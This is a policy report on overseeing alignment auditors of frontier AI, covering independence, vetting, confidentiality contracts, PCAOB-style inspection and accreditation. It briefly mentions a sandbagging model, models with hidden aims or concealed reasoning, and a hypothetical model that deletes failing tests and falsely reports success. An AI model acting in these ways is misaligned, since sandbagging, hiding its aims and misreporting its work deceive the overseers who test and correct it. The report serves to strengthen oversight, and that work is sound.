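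The investigators themselves warned that this could weaken the inquiry. The main problem is that a model related to the attackers might share their tendencies and overlook or excuse what they did. The money matters less, since the credits paid for the work, not for a conclusion. Using a competitor's model would mean sending it OpenAI's confidential records. A better check would be to run an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises over a sample of the records and have people examine the cases where the two models disagreed.

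### How to keep embedded auditors independent

The best evidence for changing who appoints and pays auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

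The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether assignment, payment or the repeat measurements caused most of the effect. Smoke is also much easier to remeasure than a model's aims. Still, this was a randomised test of nearly the same problem, and it found large effects.

Anthropic has proposed a similar framework, according to The Decoder. It would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and it would rate and assign evaluators so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. With only about six organisations in the field, purely random assignment would often assign evaluators with the wrong expertise. An accreditor or regulator could instead draw at random from the organisations that hold the right endorsement and have no conflict with that developer.

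The fund would be affordable. Suppose each of six developers hosted ten auditors at $300,000 a year each, and each team ran five inquiries a year that used as much computing as METR's. The fund would cost $5 million a year per developer, or $30 million in total. For the smallest company Illinois covers, $5 million is 1% of revenue, and for Google or Meta it is a far smaller share. The developers would pay into the fund in proportion to their size, but someone else would have to decide how to spend it. If the developers controlled the budget together, an auditor who upset one of them might find the others just as reluctant to pay.

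Rotating auditors between host companies, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors, would do little for the current pilots, which last six weeks to four months. In that time, an auditor is more likely to leave without understanding the company than to become too sympathetic to it. Rotation becomes useful once auditors stay for a year or more. Barring auditors from working for the host for at least a year afterwards seems more urgent, because developers can offer salaries that a nonprofit cannot match. OpenAI's protocols already have a section on cooling-off periods.

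Boeing's delegated staff can now take concerns directly to the FAA. Transluce can take a dispute to the board committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the wider organisation. The committee is the right place for a dispute about a redaction, but an auditor that thinks the whole board is ignoring a serious danger also needs to be able to go to a regulator. An accreditor could require auditors to report any attempt to influence a finding, as British banks' testers must, and could publish the number of reports about each developer.

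Developers also want time to respond before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors gives the company time to fix findings first. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but the contract should set a fixed limit, perhaps 30 days, after which the auditor can publish even if the developer hasn't finished the fix.

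The FAA would not have learned through any of these remedies that MCAS had become more powerful. The contract should therefore also require the developer to tell auditors about any important change to a model, its training or its safeguards made after their review, and to give them internal test results that contradict its safety case. If the developer withholds such a result, the auditors should be free to withdraw their conclusion publicly.

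Of the four remedies, assignment and pooled funding should come first, because they remove the auditor's reason to please the host, while the others mostly limit its effects. They would probably need legislation, since a developer has little reason to give up the choice of its own auditor. Until then, an accreditor could count an embedded audit only if its report states who paid, who approved the team, what access the developer refused and what the developer removed from the text.

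## Vetting auditors and binding them to confidentiality

An auditor with enough access to find a hidden problem could also steal the model, pass on its training methods or publish a way around its safeguards. Developers therefore have good reason to vet auditors and require confidentiality. But a developer could also use vetting to keep out critics, or a confidentiality agreement to suppress bad findings. An accreditor can make both less likely by vetting auditors itself and refusing to count audits done under the worst confidentiality terms.

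### What an auditor could leak

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the most detailed account of these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts, with support from Google, and rated how much each type of access adds to risks such as theft and accidental exposure. The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents.

Some consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access. Alignment auditors sometimes need it. For example, UK AISI's team exposed the sandbagging model Cedar only by training it. Even chat access carries some risk, because someone could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

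The safeguards below come mostly from Hurel and colleagues. The last column shows what each can cost the audit.

| Leak or misuse | Main safeguards | Cost to the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the model's weights | Background checks; work on the developer's machines, with no way to copy files out | Auditors need permission to bring in their own tools |
| Passing on training methods | Secure rooms; access only to what the task requires; a legal duty that outlasts the job | Reviewers may miss a problem in records they did not know to ask for |
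| Revealing dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | Government clearance for the few who see the details; an agreed way to report discoveries | Many good auditors cannot get clearance |
| Revealing or trading on unreleased plans | Codenames; small teams; a ban on trading and betting | Colleagues outside the team cannot check the work |
| Tampering with the model | A separate copy, which the developer destroys afterwards | The copy may behave differently from the system in use |
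| Losing a login to hackers | Hardware keys; access that expires automatically; logs of every session | The developer may see the auditor's tests |

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Position papers on AI evaluation usually discuss only the developer's. If a developer logs every prompt for security, it also collects the auditor's private tests and could train its next model on them. A third party could hold the logs instead and open them only after a suspected leak.

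METR (2026) describes what a careful audit organisation already does. The organisation checks applicants' backgrounds and references, then trains each new employee with mock questioning. It gives every unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its output. Staff also log slips and near misses. One easy slip is forecasting on a public prediction market about something they know from work.

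No organisation can rule out a break-in. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An accreditor should want such disclosures and not punish them automatically, for the same reason that Congress softened the penalties for laboratories that report their own mistakes.

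### Background checks and government clearance

A background check covers someone's identity, work history and criminal record, and a private employer can arrange one within weeks. A government clearance lets someone see state secrets. It requires a sponsor, usually a government agency or a contractor that already handles such secrets, and officials may look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and personal life.

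UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so they go through the British government's vetting. In its job advertisements, UK AISI has required the baseline check, strongly preferred candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and reserved higher clearance for particular roles. The counter-terrorist check normally requires three years' residence in Britain, and the higher levels normally require five or ten. British officials can also be prosecuted for leaking some kinds of official information.

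The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its employees undergo federal background investigations, and those who work on classified tests need clearance. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year. Private auditors who do so mostly face lawsuits, though deliberate theft of trade secrets is a crime for anyone.

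CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that support testing in classified settings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Experts from across the government may take part, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

A June executive order extended this secrecy to the tests. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' abilities. The National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers to give the government access 30 days before release, and Defense One mentions no role for private auditors.

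Keeping these tests secret prevents criminals from learning from them and makes their contents less likely to end up in a model's training data. But an auditor without clearance could conclude that a model poses little danger while a classified result suggests the opposite, and the developer's cleared staff could not explain the mistake. A cleared official could read the draft report and tell the auditor whether any conclusion needs another look, without giving the reason. The agencies would have to agree in advance that even this answer was safe to give.

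The alternative is to get the auditors security clearances, which is slow and excludes many of them. A US clearance takes months, and at the highest level often more than half a year. A six-week pilot like Transluce's at OpenAI would end before most applicants had an answer. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify. If 30 people could lead an alignment audit, half of them were US citizens, and two-thirds of those applied and passed, there would be ten auditors for the six companies that signed the White House accord.

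An accreditor should require background checks for everyone with deep access, but security clearance only for work that involves state secrets. Most alignment work doesn't involve them. For example, an auditor can investigate whether a model hides its reasoning without learning how the model might help someone build a weapon.

The accreditor should also do the background check once and issue a pass that every developer accepts. At present, each developer can do its own screening. OpenAI, for example, may screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but OpenAI decides whether they apply. With a shared pass, a developer that objected to someone would have to give the accreditor a reason.

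### The terms that decide what an audit is worth

Developers and auditors rarely publish their contracts, but several have described the main terms:

| Agreement | Can the developer block publication? | What can it remove? | What can the auditor disclose about the limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Yes, its written approval is required | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | The contract terms are themselves confidential |
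| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | No, but a company could leave before approving the use of its information | Any of its own non-public information | METR noted removals it considered highly relevant |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, for conclusions based on non-public information | Non-public information | METR explained OpenAI's rights in its post |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, December 2026 | Only for results on internal-only models | It can request removal of non-public information | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

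**What the auditor may publish.** The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) define confidential information broadly enough to include the auditor's own work. A measurement of how often an unreleased model sabotages research would therefore be OpenAI's secret, even if the auditor designed the test. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but developers replace their models within months, so by then a finding would be mostly of historical interest. A better contract would protect technical details but always let the auditor publish its overall conclusion and any serious finding in general terms.

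An informal understanding about what a developer may review is not enough. METR understood that OpenAI would review its post on GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidentiality, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block some of those conclusions, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

METR has started to put a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the post noted. This is useful, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what is important. METR acknowledges that companies in the four-company pilot removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. It also had "a relatively high bar" for contesting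 redactions, partly because it depends on good relationships with the companies.

An accreditor could require auditors to mark each redaction where it occurs and give the reason, such as security or a customer's privacy. Someone independent of both sides should read the full version. If that person thought a redaction changed the meaning, the auditor could say so publicly.

The pilot's worst term let companies withdraw without being named. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in the report, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew when it saw the findings. An accredited auditor should have to name any company that leaves after the work has begun.

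**How long the developer has to respond.** METR sent companies a draft of the pilot report a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor corrections. A week should be long enough to correct most factual errors. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, so withholding the whole report for the 30 days suggested earlier for security fixes would take up a third of the quarter.

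OpenAI's excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, if the auditor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This does little to let an auditor warn the authorities unless a law requires the warning. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. That is the right first step because the developer can act fastest, but it fails if the developer ignores the report.

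American accountants have a better procedure. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act at a listed company and management has not dealt with it, the auditor must report it to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the commission, even if the auditor resigns. An AI audit contract could copy these steps, with a named government body in the commission's place and a shorter deadline if people were in immediate danger.

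US trade-secret law protects someone who gives a secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An auditor who reports that a model has a hidden aim may therefore not be protected, since the aim may not violate any law. California's SB 53 protects some of a developer's own employees who report serious dangers, but not auditors who work for someone else. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for "unfiltered communication" with company boards. Until a law protects auditors, they should insist on a clause that exempts good-faith warnings to regulators from the confidentiality agreement.

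Without such terms, an auditor can at least be open about its audit's limits. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". An accreditor should make this right a minimum condition.

### Who counts as trustworthy?

As developers began to promise access to outside evaluators in September 2026, critics began to criticize the evaluators. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some White House officials and AI executives think existing groups are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for ties to effective altruism.

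Some criticism concerns specific relationships. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and people who have worked at developers are well suited to evaluating models.

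METR's reply about money is fairly strong, especially since it announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August. Conflicts of interest are common because the field is small, but they can still do harm. A disclosure form should therefore cover close relatives' jobs, including any they are discussing with possible employers.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence. People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum had pointed to AEF-1 in response to Bak-Coleman's earlier criticism. Under the standard, evaluators answer whether their staff work for the developer or a direct competitor while evaluating it. METR could correctly answer "No" even though a member of its team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there.

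The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. For alignment auditors, that would cover almost the whole history of the profession. But disclosure does not exclude anyone, so a long period does little harm. An accreditor could require four years of disclosure and bar people from auditing a company for one year after they leave it, as California's register will for some roles.

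Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In similar cases, American heart specialists sensibly let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected. An auditor with ties to a competitor could likewise supply evidence but not write the conclusion.

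### Vetting for security or for opinion

Other critics object to evaluators' beliefs. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, attacks METR's chief executive for supporting open borders. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

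An auditor's view of immigration does not predict whether they will leak a model's weights. Their beliefs about AI risk are more relevant, because an auditor who thinks AI is dangerous could see deception where there is none, and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated could miss real deception. But excluding people who worry about AI would exclude most of the public. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

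An accreditor can better check for bias about AI risk by testing auditors on models with and without planted aims than by asking about their beliefs. An auditor who sees danger everywhere will raise too many false alarms on the clean models, and one who dismisses danger will miss planted aims. The accreditor can also encourage organisations to put people with different expectations on the same team and to publish the team's disagreements.

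Government clearance is not supposed to depend on a person's opinions either. The American guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, debts and drug use, not ordinary political views. But the president has broad control over clearances, and courts rarely review the merits of a refusal. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election.

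The government's own testers may also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If an accreditor required every auditor to hold a clearance, an administration that disliked an auditor's views could end that person's career by revoking their clearance. If clearance were instead an endorsement needed only for classified work, an auditor who lost it could still do unclassified work.

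## Inspecting the auditors: the PCAOB and peer review

Confidentiality agreements keep most of an alignment audit private, so readers of the audit report cannot check the work behind it. Investors have the same problem with financial audits. American accounting firms used to review one another, but after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress gave the job to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspections are a good model for overseeing alignment auditors, but its recent history shows the risk of letting one government agency control an overseer's leadership and budget.

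### What peer review missed

From 1977, the accounting profession ran a peer review programme for firms that audited listed companies. Every three years, another firm checked each firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits. The Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, monitored the reviews.

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting it had overstated its earnings. Deloitte was reviewing Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, at the time and made extra checks because of the collapse. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that Deloitte looked at 240 audits and passed Andersen without reservations. But Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002).

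One disastrous audit doesn't prove that Andersen's whole system was bad, but there were other signs that reviewers were too lenient. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes an unfinished report in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that peer reviews of the five largest firms often contained major mistakes, which the final assessments often ignored. The SEC dropped the report after a new chairman, who had been a lawyer for all five firms, took over in August 2001, though nobody has shown that he ordered this.

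GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, describes several weaknesses in the system:

- The quality standards were so general that a firm with weak practices could still pass.
- An expert panel wanted reviewers to treat the Public Oversight Board as their main client, instead of the firm under review. The profession's association refused.
- The Public Oversight Board's charter capped its budget at $5.2 million.
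- Disciplinary investigators could not compel anyone to testify, and they usually waited two or three years for lawsuits to finish. They kept their proceedings confidential.

Peer review did give clients some information. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. But GAO called the self-regulatory system "broken", and Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002. IFAC's *Do audit inspections improve audit quality* counts similar regulators in 54 jurisdictions.

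### How a PCAOB inspection works

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least every three years. In 2024 it inspected over 230 firms and reviewed more than 900 audits, according to PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures* explains the steps:

1. Inspectors choose which finished audits to review, and which parts of them. They pick some at random and others because the risk of error is high. The firm has no say.
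2. They read the working papers, which record what the audit team checked and concluded, and interview the team.
3. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing. The firm can reply.
4. The board publishes a report. Part I.A covers audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. Parts I.B and I.C cover other breaches of the rules, including those on independence. The report does not name clients. Part I.A gives each one a letter and its industry, and leaves out the industry if that could reveal who the client is.
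5. Criticism of the firm's quality controls goes into Part II, which the board keeps private for 12 months. If the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then, the board publishes the criticism.
6. Inspectors can refer serious cases to the board's enforcement staff, the SEC or other authorities.

A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence when it signed the opinion. The client's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures but not the client's books.

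The board can fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration, but for years it rarely punished the largest firms. *How an Agency You've Never Heard of*, an older count by the watchdog group POGO, found 808 seriously deficient audits by the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against these firms or their staff and fined the firms $6.5 million in total. Many deficiencies don't deserve a fine, but with so few cases the firms had little to fear beyond embarrassment.

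Inspections also depend on surprise. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect, and another PCAOB employee later leaked more lists. Senior KPMG staff had colleagues review and improve the files for those audits before inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner who heard about the lists reported the leak in 2017, and the firm dismissed several people. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for its auditors' cheating on internal training exams. An overseer of AI alignment auditors should therefore tell very few people which audits it will inspect, and bar inspectors from quickly joining a firm they have inspected.

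### Have audits improved?

The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026, come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Most of the earlier figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and the PCAOB.

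| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four | BDO | Grant Thornton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 29% | 12% | – | – |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% | – | – |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% | – | – |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% | 86% | 54% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| 2025 | – | 8% | 34% | 33% |

Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so these figures don't estimate how many audits are bad overall. PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* also warns that results may not be comparable between years or firms.

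George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the 2025 figure suggests. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), Kramer puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at one in 14,000. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report, then ask the SEC to review the final one before publication. Kramer suspects the board or the SEC removed findings, but admits this is speculation.

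The calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose similar audits in both years. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Both explanations could be partly right, but outsiders can't check because the law keeps the appeals secret. A body overseeing AI alignment auditors could avoid this doubt by publishing how many findings it dropped or softened after an appeal, and why.

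Academic studies offer better evidence that inspection helps. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their countries refused. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies before and after inspections of their auditors began. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises afterwards, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Both studies measure audit quality indirectly, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

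The published reports seem less useful than the inspections. Lennox and Pittman (2009) found that audit clients did not see the reports as a valuable signal of quality. This is unsurprising, because the board keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls private for a year. A year would be far too long for alignment auditors, since a developer might release several models in that time. Three months would be more reasonable.

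### The PCAOB's position in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget, then replaced all but one member. According to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, the 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, with a planned fall in staff from 864 to 817. The budget also cuts the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. The board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

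The PCAOB is still a large inspectorate, but firms now have more reason to resist it. In July, a major law firm said there had "never been a better time" to challenge the board's findings. The board has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

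The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality controls and use reviews of individual audits to confirm how those controls work. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* argues that inspectors now infer too much about a firm from a small, non-statistical sample of audits. The criticism is fair, but the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets* gives a reason to hesitate before abandoning the current reviews, which is that they may have done the most to improve audits. Andersen's case also supports caution, because Deloitte had reached a favourable conclusion about Andersen's quality controls. An inspector of alignment auditors should always examine some audits in detail.

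### A similar body for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues model their nonprofit "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB. It would grant and revoke accreditation, set standards, inspect auditors, investigate failures and fine auditors for serious violations. As a nonprofit, it could pay inspectors more than the government does, which matters because they could work for an AI developer instead.

The paper suggests four guards against capture by industry or a government:

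- Several governments appoint and remove board members.
- The money comes from several sources.
- The body has transparent rules on conflicts of interest.
- Many board members come from outside both AI and auditing.

The PCAOB already has versions of some of these safeguards. Accountants may hold only two of its five seats, and its money comes mainly from fees on listed companies and brokers. Yet the SEC could replace most of the board and halve its members' pay. Congress also protected members from dismissal, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

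Appointment by several governments is therefore the most valuable safeguard on the list and the hardest to get. A White House that asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI would probably not let foreign governments help choose who inspects the auditors of American companies. A budget fixed by law for several years would be easier to get and would at least make it harder to punish the overseer for an unwelcome report.

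### A worked example: inspecting an alignment audit

Suppose an audit organisation examines a model in March and reports no sign that the model deceives its users. In July, the developer discovers that the model sometimes deletes a failing test during long coding tasks and reports success. An inspector must decide whether the auditor should have found this.

The inspector would need these records:

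- the contract, the access the auditor asked for and anything the developer refused
- the audit plan, with a reason for choosing each test
- every transcript, the AI judge's scores and a log of which transcripts people read
- the prompts, settings and software versions
- draft reports, the developer's comments and any findings the auditor dropped.

A financial auditor keeps its own working papers, but many of these records may exist only on the developer's premises. The audit contract should therefore require the developer to keep them in a sealed archive and open it to the inspector. The archive should include a frozen copy of the model, with the instructions, tools and safeguards it had during the audit. The inspector could then repeat much of the work:

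| Part of the audit | Can the inspector rerun it? |
| --- | --- |
| Behavioural tests | Yes, but the model's answers vary, so the inspector should compare rates |
| The AI judge's scoring | Yes, on the saved transcripts, if the same judge model is still available |
| Analysis of activations | Yes. The same model and text should give almost the same numbers |
| Interviews and tests of company controls | No. People and systems will have changed, so the inspector must rely on notes and logs |

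If the auditor saw some other misbehaviour in 12 of 400 runs, a faithful rerun would usually produce between 3 and 21 cases. A result well outside that range would suggest that the archived model or settings differ from those in the audit, or that the auditor's records are wrong.

To judge whether the auditor's miss was reasonable, the inspector should first measure how often the fault occurs, perhaps by giving the frozen model 5,000 long coding tasks. Suppose the auditor had run 200. If the model deletes a test in one task in 1,000, the auditor had an 18% chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so in one task in 50, the chance was 98%, so the evidence is probably in the transcripts and the inspector should find out why nobody reported it.

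The inspector should judge the auditor by the tools available in March, even if newer software now finds the fault in minutes. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat the audit with the same access. That auditor shouldn't know about the fault. If the second auditor finds it, this alone doesn't prove the first was careless. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, two people's combined audits found more than one person's did, so competent auditors can easily miss different things.

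| What the inspector learns | Judgement |
| --- | --- |
| The fault was too rare to show up in a sensible number of tests, and the report stated how many the auditor ran | Reasonable miss |
| The developer refused the access needed to find it, and the report said so | Reasonable miss, and a complaint against the developer |
| The AI judge passed transcripts that showed the fault, and nobody checked a sample of its passes | Deficiency |
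| The developer's incident log mentioned deleted tests, but the auditor ran no long coding tasks | Deficiency |
| Staff found the fault and dropped it because the developer objected | Referral for discipline |

As in a PCAOB inspection, the inspector judges the evidence the auditor had when it signed the report. An auditor that wrote that the model "does not deceive users" would have a deficiency even if deception was very rare, because no set of tests could support that claim. The inspector should also review audits of models that have caused no trouble, since a careless auditor may have been lucky.

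### Inspection or peer review in a small field

Peer review has a large advantage for alignment auditing because the best-qualified reviewers already work for the audit organisations. If 30 people can lead an audit, an inspectorate that hired five would take a sixth of them away from auditing. But with only about six organisations, each reviewer would know that the organisation they were reviewing might soon review theirs. Some of the organisations also share donors and advisers.

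An overseer of AI audits could probably afford to inspect every one. The PCAOB's 2026 budget, which covers everything it does, is about $400,000 for each audit it reviewed in 2024. At that rate, inspecting ten AI audits a year would cost $4 million, though rerunning tests might add a lot. If the overseer inspected every audit, there would be no secret list of selected audits to steal, but it would still have to keep secret which parts of each audit it planned to rerun.

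For now, the best arrangement is probably a small permanent staff that runs each inspection and borrows reviewers from universities, governments and other audit organisations. The inspectorate would choose and pay the reviewers, own their findings and publish the report, so it would be their client, much as the expert panel wanted for accountants. The report should name the developer and the model, because there are so few companies that readers would quickly work out who "Developer A" was.

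An accreditor could start inspecting auditors without a new law by making access to their records a condition of accreditation. It could not force a developer to open its archive, though, and its strongest sanction would be to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would hurt the auditor only if developers or their regulators cared whether it was accredited.

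## Whether to accredit now or wait

The main reason to wait is that once developers and regulators care whether an auditor is accredited, a bad scheme can do harm by leading people to trust weak audits. But companies are already hiring auditors, which is the main argument for starting now. Provisional accreditation should probably begin in 2027, based on tests using models with planted flaws, and have no legal weight until the results justify it.

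### Three positions

Supporters of immediate accreditation accept that the first standards will be poor. Brundage and colleagues write that accreditation standards "can establish and then progressively raise the bar for competency", which gives people a reason to acquire the skills. In its July analysis of California's SB 813, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI: "We need a baseline for who can credibly evaluate AI systems". In Europe, a think tank named interface called for the EU's AI Office to run "a clear accreditation scheme" for evaluators.

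The large developers have moved towards this position. In 2024, Anthropic wanted third-party testing but thought it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026, it wanted a law requiring developers to hire independent evaluators within six months and asked the government to explore licensing them. OpenAI endorsed both California auditor bills in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that "the greater risk now is waiting too long" and that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities.

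The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, was the leading advocate of waiting. BSA (2025) said AI auditing lacked standards for audits, rules for auditors' conduct, and enough resources to do the work. BSA (2026) warned that designating auditors early risked "prematurely privileging particular methodologies". It also correctly noted that SB 813 doesn't require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of successful audits or independently validated methods. California could therefore endorse an organisation whose methods don't work, which is the strongest objection to the law.

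Some opponents might object even if audit methods were validated. BSA would rather have companies assess their own risks. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) likewise asked legislators to replace outside audits with self-assessment in another bill, which covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring. It argued that an audit mandate would "effectively grant a monopoly today" to the few existing auditors and let them charge inflated fees. At least one BSA member disagrees with BSA about SB 813. BSA's August 2026 letter against the bill lists OpenAI as a member, but OpenAI endorsed the bill 15 days later.

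The third position is to register and oversee auditors now without approving any method. California's AB 1405 began this way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the original bill "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". A register lets people see who the auditors are and complain about them, while leaving researchers free to find out which methods work.

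But registration could be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that an earlier version of the register would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. If 500 auditors joined and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year. The Chamber's coalition called even this bill premature.

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts on certification in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was "consistently one of the final governance elements to mature", after principles, standards and assessment techniques. This finding could support waiting, but CDEI concluded that people should not wait passively, and that discussing certification early would help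 it fit the standards as they developed. The finding summarizes interviews without giving dates or counts, so it doesn't show that the fields that certified late did better.

### How early accreditation could lock in weak methods

**Checklists reward what is easy to test.** One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet parts of the ISO 42001 standard with very little effort or an enormous amount, and complained that the standard wasn't much use if you could "build a Walmart between the two".

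New York City's law on AI hiring tools shows the risk of testing too narrowly. Since 2023, employers that use such tools have needed a yearly bias audit based on the "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. A tool that picked applicants at random would score almost perfectly. The law also left employers to decide whether it covered them. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An alignment accreditor's test could also be too narrow if it only counted how many standard scenarios an auditor ran.

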